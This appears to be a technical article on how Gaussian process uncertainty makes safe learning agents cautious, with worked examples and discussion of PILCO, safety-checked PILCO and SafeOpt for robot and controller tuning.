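# Gaussian process uncertainty as a source of caution in safe learning agents

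## How a Gaussian process measures its own uncertainty

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about a system by acting on it when some actions can cause damage. For example, a flying robot that tunes its own controller has to try different settings to find a good one, but a bad setting can send it into a wall. One family of methods uses a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a limited number of measurements and gives a standard deviation for every prediction. The agent, the program that picks the actions, subtracts a multiple of that standard deviation from the prediction and takes an action only if the result still counts as safe. With little data, the standard deviation is large and few actions are permitted. New measurements shrink it, and the range of permitted actions usually grows.

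Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes safe learning algorithms as conservative at first, when uncertainty is large, and more confident as they acquire data, while remaining safe throughout. Its example is an autonomous flying vehicle that must not crash into obstacles. The vehicle starts by hovering. Once it has gathered data on hovering, it flies slowly so that it can always stop in time, and it flies fast only later. Most learning algorithms instead explore by trying actions at random, so they eventually try every action, including disastrous ones.

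Berkenkamp sets aside another source of unsafe behavior, an incorrect objective. An agent with such an objective would misbehave even with a perfect model of its environment. GP methods assume that someone has already correctly specified what counts as safe, but that the agent does not know in advance which actions meet that requirement.

### The prior and the kernel

Let f(x) be the unknown function. For the flying robot, x might be a controller setting and f(x) the smallest distance to a wall during a test flight with that setting. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each random variable is the value of f at one input. The possible values at a single input follow a bell curve, and the values at fifty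 inputs together follow a fifty-dimensional bell curve, in which some of them tend to rise and fall together.

The GP before any data is the prior. It has two ingredients. One is a mean function, which most authors set to zero for convenience. The other is the kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x') and so determines how much a measurement in one place reveals about the function somewhere else. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

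k(x, x') = s² exp( −(x − x')² / 2ℓ² )

The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. The lengthscale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move along the x axis before the function's value can change much. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between the function's values at two points is 0.61 when the points are 1 apart, 0.14 when they are 2 apart, and 0.01 when they are 3 apart. A measurement three lengthscales away is therefore nearly useless for predicting the function's value. The signal variance, the lengthscale and the variance of the measurement noise are the hyperparameters.

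The form of the kernel matters as well as its settings, because it determines how smooth the functions are (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). The squared exponential kernel produces infinitely differentiable functions. The Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness parameter, allow rougher ones.

### From prior to posterior

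The agent now takes n measurements. Each one returns yᵢ = f(xᵢ) plus a random error with variance σₙ². Conditioning the prior on these measurements gives another GP, the posterior, and for Gaussian noise there are exact formulas for its mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measured values, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between the new input x and each measured input. The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance σ²(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a term for how much the measurements reduce uncertainty about f(x). Far from all the data, the entries of k(x) are close to zero, so this term is also close to zero, and the posterior mean and variance are close to their prior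 values.

The number σ(x) covers only part of what an agent cannot predict. In current terms, used in Krause and Hübotter's textbook *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, such as noise in the observations. Under a test in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, aleatoric uncertainty is whatever the learner still could not predict if it knew the true probability distribution of the outcomes.

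In GP regression, σ²(x) is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and σₙ² is the aleatoric part. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the standard deviation of f at an input is about 0.1 after one measurement there and about 0.01 after a hundred, and it keeps falling toward zero with further measurements. The next reading will still scatter by about 0.1 because of the noise. The variance for predicting a reading, rather than f itself, is therefore σ²(x) + σₙ².

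### Two measurements

A small example shows how these formulas make an agent cautious. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero, a noise variance of 0.01, and a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1. An action x is safe if f(x) is above 0. The agent treats every value within β = 2 posterior standard deviations of the mean as possible, so it certifies x as safe when the lower confidence bound μ(x) − 2σ(x) is above 0.

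With no data, μ(x) = 0 and σ(x) = 1 everywhere, so the lower bound is −2 everywhere. The agent cannot certify any action as safe, so it cannot take a first step. Berkenkamp calls a safe starting point the minimal assumption for safe learning. Someone has to supply one action, or one crude policy, that is known to be safe without relying on the model, even if it performs terribly. For a car that must stay on a track, this could be standing still or creeping along the middle of the lane.

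Suppose, then, that an engineer vouches for x = 0. The agent measures there and reads 1.5. With one measurement the matrix K + σₙ²I is just the number 1.01, and the formulas become

μ(x) = (1.5 / 1.01) exp(−x²/2)

σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

The lower bound reaches zero where μ²(x) = 4σ²(x). With u = exp(−x²), this becomes 2.206u = 4 − 3.960u, so u = 0.649 and x = ±0.66. From one reading, the agent has certified everything between −0.66 and 0.66.

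It can now test x = 0.6, which lies just inside. Say it reads 1.4. The kernel value between the two inputs is 0.835, and solving the two-by-two system gives

μ(x) = 1.072 exp(−x²/2) + 0.500 exp(−(x − 0.6)²/2)

The safe set, the actions the agent currently certifies as safe, now runs from −0.73 to 1.24. The right edge has moved by 0.58, while the left edge, which is far from the new measurement, has moved by only 0.07.

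| x | μ, σ after one measurement | lower bound | μ, σ after two measurements | lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49, 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.49, 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 1.24, 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.40, 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.90, 0.80 | −0.69 | 1.11, 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.48, 0.95 | −1.41 | 0.68, 0.63 | −0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.20, 0.99 | −1.78 | 0.33, 0.87 | −1.42 |

At x = 1.0, the mean was 0.90 after the first reading, well within the safe range, but the agent stayed away because σ was 0.80. The second reading raised the mean a little, but the lower bound rose mostly because σ fell to 0.28.

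### Surprising data do not widen the interval

The formula for σ²(x) contains the inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not the observed values y. With fixed hyperparameters, the computed uncertainty therefore depends on where the agent measured but not on what it found there. Rasmussen and Williams note this in *Regression* as a property of the Gaussian distribution.

Garnett (2023), in the chapter *Gaussian Processes* of the textbook *Bayesian Optimization*, considers a function value with prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and a single measurement whose correlation with that value is ρ. If the reading is z standard deviations from its predicted mean, the posterior mean is μ₀ + σ₀ρz and the posterior standard deviation is σ₀√(1 − ρ²). The surprise z therefore changes the mean but not the uncertainty.

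This is awkward for a safety method. If the second reading in the example, at x = 0.6, had been −3 instead of 1.4, it would have been about 7.5 standard deviations from the model's prediction of 1.24, which had a standard deviation of 0.57. The agent would also have just taken an unsafe action that it had certified as safe. Most engineers would conclude that the model is wrong and trust it less everywhere.

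The GP's σ(x) stays exactly as in the table. On the right, the mean falls to about −5 at x = 1.24, so the agent will keep away from there. On the left, the mean rises from 1.14 to 3.95 at x = −0.6, because a smooth function that drops from 1.5 to −3 within a distance of 0.6 was probably even higher further left. The interval around the mean is no wider than before, so the left edge of the safe set moves out from −0.73 to −1.73. The reading should discredit the model, but it instead leads the agent to treat another full lengthscale as safe in a region where it has never measured.

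Other models behave differently here. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call this feature of the GP "somewhat disappointing" and propose a Student-t process, which has heavier tails and whose uncertainty does respond to the measured values. Its posterior variance is the GP's multiplied by

(ν + d − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

where ν is a parameter above 2 that controls how heavy the tails are and d = yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y measures how surprising the data are as a whole. On average d equals n, the number of measurements, if the prior is right. Larger values of d widen the interval and smaller ones narrow it.

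With ν = 5 and readings of 1.5 and 1.4, d is 2.3 against an expected 2, and the standard deviation grows by 3 percent. With readings of 1.5 and −3, d is 58.6, the standard deviation becomes 3.5 times as large, and the left edge of the safe set moves in from −1.73 to −0.82. This removes most of the unwarranted expansion of the safe set, though the edge is still slightly further out than after the reading of 1.4 because the mean on the left has risen.

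The readings can affect a GP's σ(x) indirectly if the agent re-estimates the hyperparameters from the data as it goes.

### When the prior is wrong

The discussion so far has taken the prior as given. A prior is misspecified when its kernel, hyperparameters or noise model do not fit the true function. The error carries over directly to σ(x), which depends only on the prior and the measured inputs.

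The lengthscale is the easiest setting to get wrong in a dangerous direction. In the one-measurement example, the certified distance is proportional to the lengthscale. If the engineer had assumed ℓ = 3 when the function came from a prior with ℓ = 1, the same reading of 1.5 would have certified everything out to 1.97 instead of 0.66. At x = 1.9, inside that region, the chance that the action is unsafe is about 2 percent under the assumed lengthscale but 40 percent under the correct one.

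Setting ℓ too small instead reduces performance. With ℓ = 0.3, the agent would certify points only out to 0.20 and would need many more measurements to cover the same region.

Such errors do not always show in the data. Rasmussen and Williams demonstrate this in *Regression* with data generated from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They set the lengthscale to a wrong value and fitted the remaining hyperparameters to the data. With the lengthscale at 0.3, the fitted noise level fell to 0.00005, and the model fitted a sharp wiggle through two nearby readings that differed only by noise. With the lengthscale at 3, the fitted noise level rose to 0.89, and the model treated real variation in the function as noise. The other hyperparameters compensated for the wrong lengthscale in both cases, but on the full dataset the correct settings still had a clearly higher marginal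 likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. An agent at the start of exploration has far fewer data points, so the same comparison may not reveal the error.

### Calibration and coverage

Whether to trust the stated uncertainty depends partly on what we require of it. One requirement is calibration. The confidence interval at x is the range μ(x) ± βσ(x), and a calibrated model's intervals contain the true value as often as the stated confidence implies. For a Gaussian distribution, μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, the model is overconfident.

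That requirement concerns one typical input at a time, which is called pointwise coverage. A safe agent needs uniform coverage, which means that the truth lies inside the interval at all inputs and all times at once. The agent compares lower bounds across all the actions it might take, and repeats this after every measurement, so a single input where the interval fails can cause an accident.

Pointwise coverage is much weaker than uniform coverage. With β = 2, the interval covers the truth at any one input with probability 95.4 percent. For 100 inputs so far apart that their values are practically independent, the chance that all 100 intervals cover the truth is about 1 percent. Safety depends only on the lower ends of the intervals, but the chance that all of those hold is still only about 10 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore be almost certain to be wrong for at least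 one input. For a finite set of inputs, a crude fix is to divide the permitted failure probability among them. Allowing each of the 100 inputs a failure probability of 0.05 percent ensures that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 95 percent, but it requires raising β from 2 to about 3.5. A continuous range of inputs requires further assumptions about how much the function can vary between neighboring points.

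Berkenkamp builds the uniform requirement into the definition of a "well-calibrated" model. There must be a sequence of scaling factors βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x) for all inputs x and all steps n jointly,

where δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. This is much stronger than calibration in the ordinary sense, and a test that checks predictions against held-out data one point at a time says little about whether it holds.

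### A random function or a fixed one

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" does not specify what is random. On the Bayesian reading, the function is random and drawn from the prior. A 95 percent interval then means that, given the prior and the data, the function has a 95 percent probability of passing through it. The figures of 2 and 40 percent above have this Bayesian meaning.

In the frequentist view, the function f is fixed but unknown. A particular robot has one response to each controller setting, and the only randomness is in the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that safe Bayesian optimization, which searches for a system's best setting by trial while trying never to test an unsafe one, is typically a frequentist problem. Uncertainty bounds that hold for most functions drawn from the prior may still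 fail for this robot if its response is rare under the prior. The posterior standard deviation is a Bayesian quantity, so turning it into a frequentist guarantee requires a further argument, with an assumption about f in place of the prior, because otherwise f could take any value between two measurements.

The usual assumption is a limit on the function's RKHS norm. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that one can build out of a given kernel. Place a kernel-shaped bump at each of several points xᵢ, multiply each bump by a positive or negative weight αᵢ, and add them up. The result is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and its norm ‖f‖ is given by

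‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The space also contains the limits of such sums. According to Kanagawa and colleagues, the norm is large when the function takes large values or is not smooth. The norm depends on the kernel, so a function that counts as rough under a long lengthscale may not under a short one.

The posterior mean is also a sum of this form, with one bump per measurement. In the worked example, the gentle curve fitted to the readings 1.5 and 1.4 has weights of 1.07 and 0.50 and a norm of 1.5. The curve fitted to 1.5 and −3 falls much more steeply. This requires two large bumps that nearly cancel, with weights of 12.5 and −13.3, and gives a norm of 7.4.

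What connects the norm to safety is another result that Kanagawa and colleagues present. For noise-free measurements, σ(x) equals the largest error that the posterior mean can make at x when the true function has norm 1. Scaling up, a function with norm at most B satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B σ(x)

at every x, whichever inputs the agent has measured. This is uniform coverage with no probability in it at all, and B does the work of β. With β = 2 the interval is certain to contain any function of norm up to 2 and may miss a rougher one. Measurement noise adds a further term to β and brings the failure probability δ back in.

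The Bayesian and frequentist assumptions are not equivalent. If the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared exponential kernel on an interval, a function drawn from the GP prior lies outside it with probability one, because the function is slightly too rough to have a finite norm. Kanagawa and colleagues warn against overstating this difference, since under suitable conditions the draws belong to a slightly larger space of the same type. Still, a guarantee for functions of norm at most B does not automatically cover draws from the prior.

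Both the Bayesian and frequentist guarantees depend on something the agent does not observe. The Bayesian guarantee requires the right prior, and the frequentist one requires a number B at least as large as the norm of a function that is only partly known. Fiedler and colleagues consider such a number very difficult to derive from the knowledge that engineers actually have. Measurements alone cannot provide it, because the function could have a narrow spike between any two measured inputs, and a tall enough spike makes the norm arbitrarily large.

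## PILCO: a cart-pole controller that plans with its uncertainty

The agent in the worked example subtracts 2σ(x) from its prediction and compares the result with a threshold. *PILCO* (probabilistic inference for learning control; Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) instead uses a GP to predict how a machine will move over a whole trial, carries the uncertainty forward from each moment to the next, and looks for the controller with the lowest expected cost. It has no threshold or safe set. PILCO was an early case of an agent planning with GP uncertainty, and it learned some control tasks from less than a minute of experience. It was designed to learn quickly rather than safely, and whether it behaves cautiously depends on the cost function as much as on the GP.

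### Model bias

PILCO is a reinforcement learning method, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so that its total penalty is low. A model-based agent first learns a model that predicts what its actions will do, then tests candidate controllers in the model instead of on the machine. This reduces the number of real trials, but it risks model bias, the error of planning as if a model learned from little data were exact.

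Many different functions fit a handful of measurements equally well, and their predictions differ where there are no data. If an agent picks one of these functions as its model and plans far ahead, the plan soon reaches states the agent has never visited. The model's predictions there are close to arbitrary, but the agent treats them as certain. Optimizing the controller can make this worse, because the search favors controllers whose performance the model overestimates.

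The remedy is to average over all the plausible functions instead of picking one. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, had already used model uncertainty to plan for systems that must not fail catastrophically while they learn, with a Bayesian regression model other than a GP. Schneider wanted to limit exploration, whereas reinforcement learning researchers commonly assumed that an agent should explore aggressively. He demonstrated the method on a simulated four-dimensional control problem. Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the averaging, replaced the model with a GP, and found a way to do the calculation without random sampling.

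### The learning loop

PILCO's main test was the cart-pole task. A cart runs on a track with a pendulum hanging from it, and the controller can push the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons. It has to swing the pendulum up and balance it upright in the middle of the track. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The controller is a weighted sum of 50 bell-shaped functions of the state, with 305 adjustable parameters.

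PILCO begins with random pushes and records what happens. For each state variable, it then fits a GP that predicts the variable's change over one time step from the current state and the force. Each GP has a squared exponential kernel, and PILCO chooses the hyperparameters that maximize the marginal likelihood. Because the GPs have a prior mean of zero, they predict no change in the state far from the data.

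To judge a controller, PILCO has to predict a whole trial. The GP formulas require a known input, but after one predicted step the state is already uncertain. PILCO describes it with a Gaussian distribution and pushes that distribution through the GP. The exact result is not Gaussian and has no usable formula, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is moment matching. In one dimension, for an uncertain input x with mean m and variance v, the predicted change Δ has

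E[Δ] = E[μ(x)]

Var[Δ] = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)]

where the averages on the right run over the possible values of x. The term E[σ²(x)] is the GP's own uncertainty, averaged over the places where the machine might be. The term Var[μ(x)] arises because the machine would move differently from different places. Both have exact formulas for this kernel, since the integral of one bell curve multiplied by another is a standard result. The next state then has mean m + E[Δ] and variance v + Var[Δ] + 2Cov[x, Δ], and PILCO feeds it into the following step. In the full version, the input also includes the force, which is uncertain because it depends on the uncertain state.

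Another method replaces the curve μ(x) with its tangent at m. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen found this method 5 to 10 times faster than moment matching but often overconfident. For example, if μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) and x has mean 0 and variance 1, the tangent at the peak is flat, so the method predicts a value of exactly 1 with no spread from the input. The correct mean is 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.28. In simulation, PILCO solved the cart-pole task in about 95 percent of test runs with moment matching and in about 83 percent with tangents.

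PILCO computes the expected cost at each step from the predicted distribution and adds up the results. Every operation so far has a formula, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the total with respect to each of the 305 parameters. An optimizer adjusts the parameters until the total stops falling. The machine runs the new controller only after this optimization, for a single trial. PILCO then adds the measurements to its data, refits the GP and starts again.

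### Seconds of experience

Deisenroth and Rasmussen's controller learned to swing up and balance the pendulum on a real cart-pole system from 17.5 seconds of experience. They also tested PILCO on a cart carrying a double pendulum and on a realistic simulation of a robotic unicycle.

| Task | State variables | Controller parameters | Trials | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 305 | at most 10 | about 20 s |
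| Cart with double pendulum | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |

The learned controller kept the unicycle upright in about 93 percent of 1,000 test runs, and some of the failures began from positions that the motors were too weak to correct. For the cart-pole task, Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared PILCO with seven earlier methods, published between 1999 and 2010, that also learned without expert knowledge. PILCO needed at most a tenth as much interaction as any of them, although two (one by Riedmiller and one by van Hasselt) only had to balance the pole, not swing it up. Only two of the seven learned a model of the dynamics, so much of PILCO's advantage over the other five may come from using a model at all.

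In a better test of the uncertainty itself, Deisenroth and colleagues discarded the GP's variance on the simulated cart-pole and kept everything else, including the GP's mean. Learning succeeded 94.52 percent of the time with the variance and never without it. The initial random pushes do not bring the pendulum near upright, so the model has to extrapolate there. Without the variance, the predicted trajectories were essentially arbitrary and ended far from the target, so the optimizer had almost no gradient to follow.

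### When uncertainty lowers the cost

That experiment shows that uncertainty helps PILCO learn, which is different from making it cautious. PILCO's cost depends on the distance d to the target. Measured in units of a chosen cost width, it is

c = 1 − exp(−d²/2)

The cost is zero at the target and levels off at 1 far away. Suppose that the planner predicts a state whose mean is at distance d, with standard deviation s. In one dimension the expected cost is

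1 − (1 + s²)^(−1/2) exp( −d² / (2(1 + s²)) )

| Distance of the mean, d | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

At the target, uncertainty can only raise the expected cost, so the agent avoids it. Three cost widths away (d = 3), the agent is almost certain to incur the full cost if the prediction is exact, while a wide distribution has some chance of reaching the target, so the agent seeks uncertainty. The switch comes at d = 1. For any larger d, expected cost falls as the distribution's standard deviation s grows, until 1 + s² equals d². In the simulated cart-pole task, the pendulum was 0.5 meters long and the cost width was 0.25 meters, so the hanging tip started four cost widths from its target.

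Deisenroth and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent explores when it is far from its goal and stops exploring when it is close. Exploring does no damage on a cart-pole. With an obstacle nearby, the same cost function would draw the agent toward poorly known states, and since the cost never exceeds 1, a crash would count no worse than an ordinary miss. A quadratic cost d²/2 has expected value (d² + s²)/2, which rises with s at every distance, so the same GP with the same σ(x) would produce an agent that always avoids uncertainty. PILCO's designers preferred the cost that levels off because a quadratic cost concentrates on the worst deviation, which makes the derivatives less useful early on, when uncertainty is large.

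### Obstacles as penalties

An agent that should stay away from something needs a cost function that penalizes getting close to it. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011), in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used PILCO to teach a $370 robot arm to stack foam blocks. The arm had no sensors of its own, so a depth camera tracked the block in the gripper. The arm was also so flimsy that a tap on its base made the gripper swing about 2 centimeters. In one experiment the gripper started below the top of the tower, so a direct path to the target would hit the blocks already in place.

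Each block of the tower had a bell-shaped penalty around it. When the predicted path passes outside a penalty region, as it usually does, uncertainty favors caution because a wider distribution overlaps more of the region and raises the expected penalty. Controllers were trained for five blocks, each from four random starting points with ten training trials, both with and without the penalties.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
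|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 200 training trials | 75 | 7 |
| Blocks placed successfully in tests, average | 42% | 89% |

Both versions planned with GP uncertainty, so the drop from 75 collisions to 7 came from the penalties in the cost function. These penalties slowed learning by one or two trials. The authors acknowledge that penalties averaged over a distribution can discourage collisions but cannot strictly exclude them. In 2015, Deisenroth and colleagues wrote that the method had found paths around obstacles without a single collision, even in training, but the counts from 2011 contradict this.

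### Limiting the probability of a violation

A penalty has a weight, and someone has to choose it. If the weight is too low, the optimizer will accept a substantial chance of a crash in exchange for faster progress. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, therefore added a check to PILCO. From the predicted distributions they compute q_t, the probability that the state is safe at step t, and multiply these over the trial:

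Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

The machine may run a controller only if Q exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9 in the paper's example. The optimizer maximizes expected reward plus ξQ, where ξ is the weight on safety. If the controller fails the check, the algorithm raises ξ and optimizes again. If it passes by a wide margin, the algorithm lowers ξ after the trial.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent. With 25 steps and a probability of 0.99 at each, Q is 0.78, although the true probability could be as high as 0.99 if the same circumstances decide every step. Multiplying therefore tends to err on the cautious side, provided that each q_t is right.

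The test simulated two cars approaching a junction at the same time, with the algorithm driving one of them. Each method had 48 runs of up to 15 trials.

| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collisions per trial | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, adaptive weight | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Penalty only, weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Penalty only, weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
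| Penalty only, weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

The checked version stayed below the permitted 10 percent, but it collided slightly more often per trial than the version with a penalty weight of 10. However, it didn't require a search for that weight, which would itself cause crashes on a real system. In one of the 48 runs, the algorithm never found a controller that passed the check, so the car never moved.

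Another comparison tests the effect of the check by using the same form of penalty with and without it. With a fixed weight of 5 and no check, there were 36 collisions in 240 trials. When the algorithm started from the same weight but had to pass the check, there were no collisions in 138 trials, but the average cost was nearly twice as high (14.45 against 7.54). A fixed weight of 10 also produced no collisions.

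Polymenakos and colleagues' extended version of the paper adds two simulated tasks. In the first, the controller must heat a cold room without letting the neighboring room, which shares its air supply, exceed 20.5°C. Plain PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average and the checked version in none, with nearly the same temperature error. In the second, a swimming robot must keep its joint angles within limits. The checked version violated them in 1.0 of 10 episodes on average, which is the permitted rate. With a light penalty, the robot swam faster but had 7.4 such episodes, while with a heavy penalty it swam slower and had 0.3. *SafePILCO* (2020) turned the method into a software tool.

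The safety check depends on the GP's accuracy. It excludes controllers that are unsafe under the current model, so an error in the predicted distributions causes an error in Q.

### Model error as fresh noise

One such error is built into PILCO. The true dynamics are a single fixed function, so if the GP underestimates how far a push moves the cart, it will do so again at the next step, when the cart is in nearly the same state. But PILCO adds the model's uncertainty at each step as if it were new random noise, which would partly cancel out over time.

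Suppose a machine's position changes by the same unknown amount at every step, and the GP gives that amount a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps, the position has a standard deviation of 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. Moment matching instead adds a variance of 0.01 per step, for a total variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If there is a wall at distance 1.0, the machine has a 34 percent chance of reaching it within those 25 steps, but the planner calculates 2 percent. The ratio between the two standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of steps.

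Feedback narrows the gap between the true standard deviation and the planner's. If the controller halves any deviation at each step, the true value in this example settles at 0.20 and the planner's at 0.12. The gap is largest for long predictions without strong correction.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged the problem in the original paper, but replied that moment matching is typically conservative in other respects and that the predicted distributions in their simulations were usually not overconfident. Rasmussen later put the objection more firmly with Gal and McAllister in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, which states that PILCO underestimates uncertainty at future time steps as a result. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) calls the independence assumption in earlier work on uncertainty propagation simply incorrect.

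The direct fix is to draw one complete function from the GP and use it for an entire simulated trial, so that its errors persist from step to step. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares this approach with moment matching on PILCO's cart-pole task. Another option is to draw one state at a time and condition the GP on each draw before making the next. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), such sampling removes the independence assumption but requires a great deal of computation over long horizons. MC-PILCO, a successor to PILCO that *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) builds on, also samples many trajectories, but it draws each next state from the one-step prediction, so model errors are still independent from step to step.

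Moment matching also gives smoother derivatives and fewer local optima than sampling, as *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) points out. It is still used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which adopts PILCO's formulas for the mean and covariance.

Moment matching can also dangerously underestimate uncertainty because it forces each prediction into a Gaussian shape. In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) constructed a system in which any state between −1 and 1 shrinks toward zero and any state outside that range stays where it is. With a starting variance of 0.6 around zero, about 20 percent of trajectories start outside the range and stay there, so the true variance never falls below 0.39. Moment matching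 replaces this mixture with a single bell curve at every step, which moves probability from outside the range to inside it, and after four steps its predicted variance falls to about 0.02.

The same authors propose replacing the moment-matching check with proven bounds. At each step, they bound the worst error that a function drawn from the GP could produce anywhere in the interval of states allowed by the previous step. In a test on a simulated car in a valley, 91.6 percent of 1,000 trajectories stayed inside bounds meant to hold with 90 percent probability. However, the bounds on the car's position widened from 0.02 to 0.225 over only five actions. The bounds also assume that the true dynamics are a draw from the GP with the fitted hyperparameters, so they cover errors in carrying the uncertainty forward but not a misspecified prior.

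## SafeOpt: tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It treats a trial as a black box, whereas PILCO learns how a machine moves and predicts whole trials from that. SafeOpt tries a setting x, measures its score f(x) with some noise, and uses a GP to predict the scores of untried settings. It may run a setting only if the lower confidence bounds guarantee a score of at least h, the safety threshold. The agent in the worked example followed the same kind of rule. SafeOpt adds a way to choose the next trial and a proof that the search ends at the best setting it can safely reach.

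GP-UCB, a widely used algorithm by Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), tries whichever setting has the highest upper confidence bound μ(x) + βσ(x), so a large σ(x) makes a setting more likely to be tried. SafeOpt uses the lower bound to determine which settings the agent may try, so a large σ(x) keeps a setting off limits until nearby trials reduce it.

### One round of the algorithm

The user supplies a finite list of possible settings, a GP prior, the threshold h and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance. The user also supplies a starting set of one or more settings already known to be safe. Each round then has six steps:

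1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every setting and keep only the part that overlaps with the interval from the round before. Call the ends l(x) and u(x). Because of the overlap rule, l(x) can never fall and u(x) can never rise.
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x' joins it if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
3. Find the potential maximizers, the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest l(x) in the safe set.
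4. Find the potential expanders, the safe settings where a good result could certify something new. For these, u(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for at least one x' outside the safe set.
5. Among the potential maximizers and expanders, run the setting with the widest interval u(x) − l(x).
6. Add the reading to the data and update the GP.

The search can stop when the widest of these intervals is narrower than some accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

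The earlier worked example had threshold 0, β = 2 and settings spaced 0.1 apart. Under that kernel, a function with norm at most 2 never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, so L = 2. The reading of 1.5 at x = 0 gives a lower bound of 1.29 there, which certifies every setting within a distance of 0.64 as safe. The safe set therefore runs from −0.6 to 0.6. The intervals are widest at its two ends, where σ is 0.56, compared with 0.10 in the middle, so SafeOpt tries one of the ends next. A reading of 1.4 at x = 0.6 raises the lower bound there to 1.20, and the safe set expands to run from −0.7 to 1.1. The GP's lower bound alone gave a safe range of −0.73 to 1.24.

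Early trials usually fall near the edge of the safe set, as in this example, because the posterior standard deviation grows with distance from the data and the edge is as far from the data as the agent may go. Settings at the edge are also the most likely to be expanders. As the safe set approaches its true limits, readings at the edge come closer to the threshold, until even a reading as high as the upper bound would not be enough to certify any setting further out. These settings then stop being expanders, and the trials move to potential maximizers in the interior.

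To see whether the expanders matter, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which certifies settings in the same way but picks the certified one with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions from a GP, gave both algorithms the correct kernel, and ran each for 100 trials from each of 100 safe starting points per function. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable score. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it passed over poor settings just above the threshold, even when it needed to test them to reach better ones. Both algorithms very rarely sampled below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB did so regularly.

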